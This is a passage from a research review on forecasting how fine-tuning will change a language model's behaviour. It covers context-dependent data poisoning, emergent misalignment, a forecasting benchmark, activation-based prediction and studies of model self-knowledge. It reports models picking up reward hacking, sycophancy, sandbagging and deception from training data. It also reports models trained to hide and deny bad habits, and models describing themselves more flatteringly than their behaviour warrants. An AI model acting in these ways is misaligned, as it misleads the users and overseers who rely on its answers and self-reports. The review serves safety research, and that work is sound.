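Adding good data can even cause a model to learn an unwanted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Neither longer training nor more of Michael's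 lists had the same effect. A student trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still never used German, and training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If every list comes from a request by Michael, the student can't tell whether the hidden trait goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. It attributes the trait to the task, which never comes up in an ordinary chat. The clean lists show that the task can occur without the trait, which leaves the name. In the model, the share of the trait that appears in a chat with Michael is

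*share = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))*

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the student's tendency to stay as it was. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to about 76%. Adding unrelated data, with q = 0, leaves it at 3%. The close match with the measured 72% is no test of the formula, because the constants were free to choose. The formula does capture the general pattern, although it can't explain why one of the student models learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

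The effect also occurs with more worrying traits. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. With that instruction in place, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when reward hacking made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean, so a developer who tested the suspicious rows on their own would have seen little of this increase.

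These experiments used small models and data the researchers built for the purpose, so they don't show how often such things happen by accident. But they show that a row's effect can depend on the rows around it, so no method that scores rows one at a time can be reliable in general.

### When good training carries over

Good behaviour can also generalise in ways that are hard to foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, May 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they acted on their own and used tools. Training on a dataset containing only chats in which the model advised users about their ethical dilemmas reduced the misbehaviour to about zero, although the model used no tools in these chats and faced no dilemma itself. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about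 AIs behaving admirably also helped, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. A forecaster who assumed that the most similar training data would help most would have been right about the test but wrong about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's explanation is that advice and stories can convey the reasons for behaving well, which apply in more situations than a list of correct actions. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic found out which datasets worked by training on them.

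### A benchmark for forecasts

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether anyone can predict from a dataset how training on it will change a model's behaviour. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has more than 5,000 questions, each about one target model, one dataset and one failure mode. The forecaster must estimate the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common.

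The benchmark covers 17 target models and 32 datasets. Ten datasets each contain one kind of subtle misbehaviour in one field, such as finance advice that hides its uncertainty. Six contain ordinary questions and correct answers. The other 16 are samples of real training data, most of them with a known share of bad rows mixed in. The 16 failure modes include sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, refusing harmless requests and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

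Chen and colleagues measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, exactly one of them misaligned, and each model answered it 20 times before and after fine-tuning. They counted a failure mode as emerging only if the change passed two tests.

- The misaligned answers became more common across the 200 questions by more than chance would explain, at the usual 5% significance level.
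- The average increase was larger than the same model's normal drift, which they estimated by fine-tuning it on the six harmless datasets.

Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's sycophancy rate by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's safety margin is two standard deviations. An increase then counts as an "emerged" failure only if it exceeds 2 points. Chen and colleagues set the margin separately for each model so that harmless training would rarely trigger the rule. Very stable models have low thresholds, so some of their "emerged" failures are increases of less than one point. Excluding these small increases does not worsen the best forecaster's measured performance.

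For the main test, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable target models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine of the datasets. The forecasters could learn only from the twelve weaker models and the other datasets. A developer about to train a model more capable than any it has studied would be in a similar position. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases.

| Forecaster | What it uses | AUROC |
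|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 100 rows and a description of the task | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models | The same | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model | The same, after fine-tuning on past cases | 0.682 |
| Base rate | How often the failure emerged in past cases | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models | Also results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Also the four signals described below | 0.785 |
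| Decomposed forecaster | The four signals, combined by a regression | 0.801 |

The frontier models did badly when they had to answer directly. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse than a forecaster that ignored the dataset and based its predictions on how common each failure had been. On the rebalanced test set, where guessing is right 50% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 more than 100 rows did not help.

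The target models were slightly worse than chance at forecasting their own changes, which is evidence against the idea that a model could tell its developer what a dataset would do to it. The result doesn't show that models lack insight into themselves, because the target models were also weaker than the frontier forecasters and may be worse at forecasting in general.

### Four signals and a regression

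The decomposed forecaster splits the question into parts and uses four signals. GPT-5 first examines the dataset with search and sampling tools and writes a short report on anything in it that could corrupt a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows, and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure mode.

- The *base rate* is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
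- The *match* is the score for how coherently the data push towards this particular failure.
- The *breadth* is the dataset's highest match score for any failure mode. It matters because data that strongly encourage one failure tend to cause many others.
- The *prior tendency* is how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability, combines them:

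*x = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × match + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior tendency*

*probability = 1 / (1 + e^−x)*

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four signals are average, the probability is about 12%. If match and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to about 48%. If the base rate is also that high, the probability is about 71%.

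A closer match lowers the forecast because match and breadth are almost the same quantity, with a correlation of 0.97, and the formula uses one to correct the other. When Chen and colleagues removed match altogether, the AUROC stayed at about 0.80.

The forecaster, a simple regression on past results, had a Brier score of 0.134, a modest improvement on the score of about 0.17 from always predicting the average rate of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models available, ranked the cases almost as well when given the same four signals, but it was worse at turning them into probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than always predicting 22%.

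Reading the data clearly helped, as the AUROC fell to 0.736 without the two signals from the dataset. Those signals help a developer choose between datasets by predicting which will cause sycophancy. The base rate alone is no better than guessing for this, because it is the same for every dataset.

However, the forecaster uses very little information about the target model. For a given dataset and failure mode, the only input that differs between models is the prior tendency, which has a small weight. Chen and colleagues say their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. In their training cases, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular combinations of model and dataset, although some of that is noise. Subliminal learning is an extreme example of an effect that depends on the combination, and an auditor that reads the dataset's rows would probably miss it.

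The 426 test cases also provide less evidence than 426 independent cases would, because they come from only 27 training runs on nine datasets. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Using forecasts to clean data

A developer may also want to know which rows to remove. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to guide a filter, which removed 244 of 1,000 rows from UltraChat, an existing collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models tested picked up less misalignment from the filtered data than from all 1,000 rows.

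The benefit may not come from choosing the right rows. When Chen and colleagues instead deleted 244 rows at random, GPT-4.1 ended up less misaligned than after the forecast-based filter, but the filter beat random deletion on two other models.

They also tested GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations of up to 30 turns, and another model scored how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered data raised the score by 0.13, and fine-tuning on the filtered data raised it by 0.09. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and in conversations of up to 10 turns the filtered data showed no advantage. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, so if those results are a poor guide to behaviour in conversation, its forecasts will be too, whether or not they are used to filter data.

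### What a forecast like this is worth

The decomposed forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the rebalanced test set. As a hypothetical example of what that could mean in practice, suppose that failures emerge in 22% of cases, and that the forecaster raises an alarm in 70% of those and clears 70% of the rest. The benchmark supports the 22% figure and roughly supports an average of 70% for the other two rates, but it is an assumption that those rates are equal. Out of 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

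| | Failure emerges | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 154 | 234 | 388 |
| Cleared | 66 | 546 | 612 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 154 of the 388 alarms, or about 40%, are true, and 66 of the 612 cleared cases, or about 11%, still go wrong. If a developer went ahead with ten cleared cases and they were independent, the chance that all ten would be sound is 0.892^10, or about 32%. Without a forecaster it would be 0.78^10, or about 8%. The forecaster helps a great deal, but at least one of the ten cases would still probably go wrong.

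Real cases would not be independent, because a dataset that causes one failure often causes several. The chance that all ten cases are sound would therefore probably be higher. The 22% also applies only to a benchmark that deliberately included many bad datasets. If only 2% of a company's cases went wrong and the forecaster were just as accurate, fewer than 1% of the cleared cases would fail, but about 95% of the alarms would be false, and people might soon ignore them.

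Like the weak performance forecasters described earlier, a forecaster with 70% accuracy can help decide which datasets to examine first, but it can't replace examining them.

### Reading the model as well as the data

Some researchers examine the target model's activations before training it. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Texts that the model processes in similar ways have similar activations, so comparing activations can reveal connections between texts that a human reader would miss.

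Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a model's activations to predict which prompts would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. In the original model, they averaged the activations for the prompts in a harmful dataset and measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts were from that average. They then fine-tuned the model on the dataset and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers to the test prompts were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 means no relationship. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

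The correlation is striking but overstates the method's accuracy a little, because Li and colleagues report the layer that gave the best result and average the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. The developer must also already know that the data are harmful, since the method compares only the prompts. Datasets of good and bad medical advice on the same questions would give the same distances. The method could help testers decide where to look for problems in a modified model, but it can't help them decide whether to train the model on the data.

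In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship of the same kind. A model's activations before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless its answers were afterwards. But they had to fit their formula to scores from a model that had already been through the fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues designed a method to predict the effects of training before it happens, without anyone needing to know what is wrong with the data. They average the original model's activations over the training examples, then add that average to its activations while it answers test questions. This is meant to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. They tested the method on four datasets with hidden preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

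| Hidden preference | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but misses almost all of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The model named New York less often after training on ordinary data too, so the fine-tuning itself probably had an effect that the method does not capture. The predictions also depend on how strongly the researchers add the average activations. They tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, which a developer who did not yet know the answer could not do. On Qwen3-14B, the method took about a fifth to a quarter as much computing time as the training run, so even a reliable version would save less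 computing time than reading the data does.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made the most accurate predictions in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which studied a different kind of training. Their dataset, Dolci, contains pairs of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. To describe the replies, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features that people can often interpret, such as refusing a request or discussing religion. They predicted that features more common in the preferred replies would become more common in the model's own replies.

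After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features had changed. Their predictions of changes for particular kinds of prompts accounted for 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may not have changed the features much on those prompts.

The analysis also found that many pairs preferred the reply that complied with an unsafe request. This suggested that training would weaken the model's safeguards, and it did. The analysis correctly predicted some odder changes too, including more sycophancy about speculative physics and more links in answers on sensitive topics. This is close to what the company with the friendly chatbot needs, because nobody had to name the failures in advance. But the pairs make the task easier by showing directly which behaviour the training rewards. The study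 also covers only one model and one dataset, and someone still has to work out which of many predicted changes are bad.

### Unpredictable or only unpredicted

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that it seemed surprising because people described it as a model acquiring an evil personality. As evidence, they rewrote the same harmful content in a different format. Changing advice into code, or code into advice, reduced the misalignment by about half on average, which a general switch to an evil personality would not explain.

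They are probably right that much of the effect was predictable in principle. The distances they used existed before any training, and Chen and colleagues' forecaster did much better than chance on models and datasets it had not seen. But explaining a known effect is easier than predicting a new one. Both teams knew about emergent misalignment when they designed their methods, and they tested for failures from an existing list. The people in Betley's survey also worked from a list, but they did not know which of the outcomes on it were real. A method that predicted a new kind of side effect before anyone had observed it would be a convincing answer. Bhalla and colleagues come closest, but weaker safeguards and sycophancy were already familiar problems.

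The outcome also depends partly on factors that aren't visible in the data, such as the random seed used in training. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment on twelve open models, training each twice with different seeds. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. For Llama-3.1-70B, the alignment score fell by 2.06 points on a ten-point scale in one run and by 0.99 in the other, and only the larger drop was statistically significant. A forecaster can't know in advance how chance will affect a particular run, but it could still give a well-calibrated probability of misalignment.

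Training length also matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 in both of its runs, and misalignment appeared only after that. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. Predicting behaviour may therefore require predicting the loss first, and a prediction about a dataset is incomplete unless it specifies the training settings. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using one fixed training recipe for each model.

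Even a correct forecast of how much misalignment will appear may leave out what kind. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment sometimes differed greatly in which behaviours had worsened. The kind matters because lying and giving out dangerous information call for different responses.

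The best evidence that behaviour can be forecast from training data comes from supervised fine-tuning on about a thousand examples. AI companies train on far more and rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Their method would not transfer easily to reinforcement learning, because their forecaster reads the examples before the run, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts during the run. To predict the effect on behaviour, a forecaster would first have to predict which tricks the model will find.

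## Experiments on whether models can predict their own behaviour

A self-improving system would not need a separate forecaster if models could predict their own behaviour better than any outsider could. One reason to think they might is that everything that determines how a model will act is already in its weights. In the most direct test, however, target models did slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.448) when Chen and colleagues asked them to forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning. Most other experiments test easier predictions, about how a model behaves now or how it would respond to a different prompt, and researchers disagree about whether models have an advantage even there.

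### The test for privileged access

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't get. A correct self-description isn't enough to show privileged access. For example, a chatbot that predicts it would refuse to help build a bomb is probably right, but anyone who has used chatbots could predict the same.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a stricter test in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model on about 30,000 records of its own behaviour and a second model on the same records. Both then predicted how the first model would answer new questions. Since both had the same evidence, if the first model consistently predicted itself better than the second did, that would suggest it was using something the records did not contain.

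The models had to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character of the word they would add to "Near the summits of Mount". If a model would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so a difference in ability at the task can't alone explain the results.

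Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. GPT-4o made these predictions after the training had changed it, so it was describing its current behaviour rather than predicting the effect of a future modification.

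One possible explanation is self-simulation, in which the model works out what it would say and then reads off the property. This would fit Binder and colleagues' finding that models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or other properties of long answers, which are probably too much to simulate in one step. The training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability has no practical use yet, since anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can run the model.

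Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's sycophancy, measured by whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%. This is the paper's most relevant result for the company with the friendly chatbot.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour that did not name it, then tested whether the models could describe the behaviour without any training in self-description. A model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues later produced the same kind of self-awareness by training a tiny add-on to a model's weights, and found that it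 was specific to particular domains.

### Similar models and telling inputs

GPT-4o might predict Llama's behaviour worse than Llama does just because the two models are so different, without Llama having any special insight into itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by testing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. They measured how much more probable each model found one sentence than a slightly different one, then asked the model which sentence was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from how similar the models were.

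Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it suggests that a model nearly identical to Llama would have been a fairer comparison than GPT-4o. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey takes a middle position. He thinks models are better at modelling themselves, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this need not involve awareness of how they process information. For forecasting, awareness matters little compared with whether a similar model could have predicted the behaviour equally well.

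Models can also predict the right answer from the input alone, without introspection. In some experiments, researchers derived labels from a model's activations and treated the model's success in predicting them as introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well as the models. They also repeated an experiment in which models had to detect tampering with their activations. Four open models often reported tampering when the prompt was unusual but their activations had not been changed.

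The best recent evidence for privileged access comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Another model then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

*share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

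The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible gain in accuracy. A rise from 80% to 84%, for example, would be a fifth of the possible gain. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

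### Why self-descriptions are generic

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how often they behave in a certain way across many situations. This is closer to what a developer needs than a prediction of the second character of one answer. They tested twelve model versions from six companies on nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the behaviour occurred in each. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an exam subject, and they measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

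They then compared many ways of predicting these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, with only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own results on other conditions | 0.19 |
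| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predicted about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped the models predict behaviour, but asking them about themselves did not. Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with each model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, which is why the paper's title calls the self-descriptions generic. The models seem to be describing, in the first person, a rough theory of how AI assistants behave.

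The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so the generic question is not clearly better. A small self-specific signal also remained after Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behaviour of other models, mainly in the tests of sycophancy and demographic bias. Some evaluations had little model-specific behaviour to predict. They estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, because the same subjects were hard for all of them. In tests of whether agents break the policies they are given, the share was up to 97%, and the models still predicted themselves poorly. But those tests involve long interactions, and the models were shown only the start of each one.

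The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models put their own rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent. Given the exact questions, they put it 9 points below. Part of the reason seems to be that models answered "would you" as if they had been asked whether they approved of the behaviour, since many of the answers were exactly zero.

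Three frontier models were not significantly better at describing themselves than the smaller models, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on four newer models, and the results help to explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its next answer from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates of behaviour only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes its next answer whenever it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to a report. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model does something across thousands of prompts. They have not yet tested this hypothesis by looking inside the models.

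### A moving target

Training a model to predict itself changes its weights, which can change the behaviour it is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar measured this by fine-tuning four models to state how often they would answer "yes" to groups of questions. They focused on each model's bias towards "yes", which is how much more often it endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no".

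All four models became better at predicting their own bias, but the training also changed that bias, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and between 4 and 12 for the others. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before the training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so it had partly learned to predict its earlier behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, but their figures show the opposite, with a correlation of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new. The size of the change alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model's predictions will better match its old behaviour or its new behaviour.

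Suppose the friendly chatbot gives in to 40% of the users who wrongly correct it, and the company trains it to say so. The training happens to make it a little firmer, so it now gives in 35% of the time and its answer is already out of date. The company could go back to the original chatbot and train it to say 35% instead. Whether this works depends on how much the number in the training data affects the behaviour. A simple model is

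*new rate = 35 + k × (stated rate − 40)*

where k is the number of points by which the behaviour moves when the stated rate moves by one. The table shows what happens when each round's stated rate is the rate measured after the round before.

| k | Round 1: stated, actual | Round 2: stated, actual | Round 3: stated, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 35 | 35, 35 | 35, 35 |
| 0.5 | 40, 35 | 35, 32.5 | 32.5, 31.25 |
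| 1 | 40, 35 | 35, 30 | 30, 25 |
| 1.5 | 40, 35 | 35, 27.5 | 27.5, 16.25 |

The error is multiplied by k in each round. If k is 0, the training shifts the behaviour by the same amount whatever the stated rate is, and the second round is exactly right. If k is 0.5, the error halves each time and the two rates approach 30%. If k is 1, the error stays at 5 points, and if k is 1.5, it grows. The rounds converge only if k is between −1 and 1, which means that stated rates 10 points apart lead to behaviours less than 10 points apart. Even then, random differences between training runs would leave some error. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so we can't tell from their results what k is for real models.

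The company could also try to keep the behaviour from changing during training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question, and penalised it for departing from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, while the training labels described the original model. But where the current behaviour and the labels differed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the current behaviour.

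When Guo and colleagues varied how many of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at about 70% agreement and disappeared at 60%. The labels therefore don't all have to be up to date, which makes the problem less serious than the arithmetic above suggests. In another experiment, they added the warm conversations from Ibrahim and colleagues' study to the training data. The model's behaviour shifted, and its explanations shifted with it, although no label described the new behaviour. A friendly chatbot trained this way might be able to report that it had become more sycophantic, but only after the change had happened.

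### What if the prompt had been different?

Guo and colleagues planted the hints themselves, so they knew what might influence the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) takes its examples from ordinary use, where nobody knows beforehand what caused a behaviour. Its system runs a model on real user prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 picks out surprising behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

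In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names apparently caused the error, since it occurred in 1 of 30 attempts after the agent renamed them a and b.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. They then fine-tuned one model on about 37,000 questions about its own behaviour and another on about 40,000. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which had read the same conversations without special training.

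The skill carried over unevenly to planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user asked whether somebody had behaved badly and added an opinion. The model then had to predict whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that it would. After training, it correctly predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference, and wrongly predicted one in 9% of the others. On exam questions with hints, the figures were 83% and 53%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B correctly predicted a change in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had altered its verdict, although it ranked the cases better than this figure suggests.

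None of this required privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Training a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged removed most of the drift but did not improve the predictions.

### Asking a model what it has learned

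In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, giving each a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own habit.

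The adapter also worked on models unlike those it had learned from. AuditBench contains 56 models with hidden bad habits and extra training to deny them. An auditing agent with the adapter, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in code, using training data that looked harmless or unreadable. Agents reading the adapter's output detected the change at least once for seven of the nine models.

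This could help with the hardest row in the friendly chatbot's table, failures that no tester thought to look for. A modified copy might report that it now praises bad plans, even if nobody had asked about plans. But the adapter also reports many habits that a model doesn't have, especially when applied to the original Llama, so someone has to check each report. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapter gives models privileged access in Binder's sense. The adapter can only describe habits that training has already produced, so it can be used to test a copy but not to decide in advance whether to make one.

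### Before the weights change

These studies cover three different tasks, which are easy to confuse because the questions sound so similar.

| Task | A question for the friendly chatbot | How else to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe present behaviour | How often do you agree with users who are wrong? | Test the chatbot |
| Predict behaviour under a changed prompt | Would you have agreed if the user had not stated an opinion? | Run the other prompt |
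| Predict behaviour after a change of weights | How often will you agree after training on these thousand rows? | Train a copy and test it |

Nearly all the evidence concerns the first two tasks, where a forecast is least valuable because finding out directly takes little effort. Even when researchers changed a model's weights, they asked for its predictions afterwards. The self-forecasts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark are the exception.

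Success at the first two tasks may not carry over to the third. If models predict themselves by simulation, they can run an imaginary prompt through their current weights, but not through weights that don't exist yet. A model would first have to work out what training would do to it, just as an outside forecaster would. The methods described earlier find useful clues inside the target model, but they get them by reading its activations, not by asking it questions.

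Meanwhile, models are getting better at making the changes. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights responsible, without any training. Before the edit, the model had repeated a single sentence 549 times on one problem and never answered. The edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model must have had some idea of what the edit would do in order to choose a useful one. But the gain was measured afterwards, and predicting it or any side effects beforehand would be a separate achievement.

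Löb's theorem is no obstacle to such a forecast, since it only limits proofs.

### Whether an outside forecaster is enough

A developer doesn't need a model to understand itself if another model can predict it equally well, and the experiments mostly suggest that one can. Opus 4.8 did as well as models that had trained on tens of thousands of facts about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's past results than the model did. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster made its predictions without using the target model's opinion. Another model also has no incentive to describe the target too favourably, and its own behaviour stays the same when the target's changes.

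Access to the target's internals doesn't always help an outsider, either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting the target's activations, and its AUROC was about 0.81 with or without them. Such tools have done better at finding habits that researchers deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. *Imprint Reader* (2026) reads those traces directly and describes in words which facts and behaviours a weight update has changed. That would let an outsider do some of the work of an introspection adapter, though again only after training.

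The outside view is weakest where models differ from one another. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average behaviour of other models was the best predictor overall, but in one of the tests of whether agents break policies, its correlation with the target's behaviour was −0.09. Subliminal learning poses a similar problem for forecasts of training, because the same training data can affect one model and not another. Mayne and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's explanations contain information an outsider can't supply, though in their experiment an outsider made the predictions, using the explanations as evidence. A developer could likewise treat a model's opinion of a dataset as evidence, and weight it by how accurate the model's earlier opinions were.

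Karvonen and colleagues point out that a frontier model could only be investigated by one of roughly its own ability, because no stronger model exists, so they had Qwen3.5-397B run the experiments on itself. It produced useful training data because the labels came from measured results rather than its own judgement. The same approach could work for changes to a model's weights, but each label would then require a training run instead of a few more answers.

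## Testing a modified copy before adopting it

Most existing self-improving systems run modified copies on a set of tasks and use the scores to decide which version to build on. They can therefore select only for what the tasks measure.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The self-editing coding agent mentioned at the start is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit whole files, and repeats the following steps.

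1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
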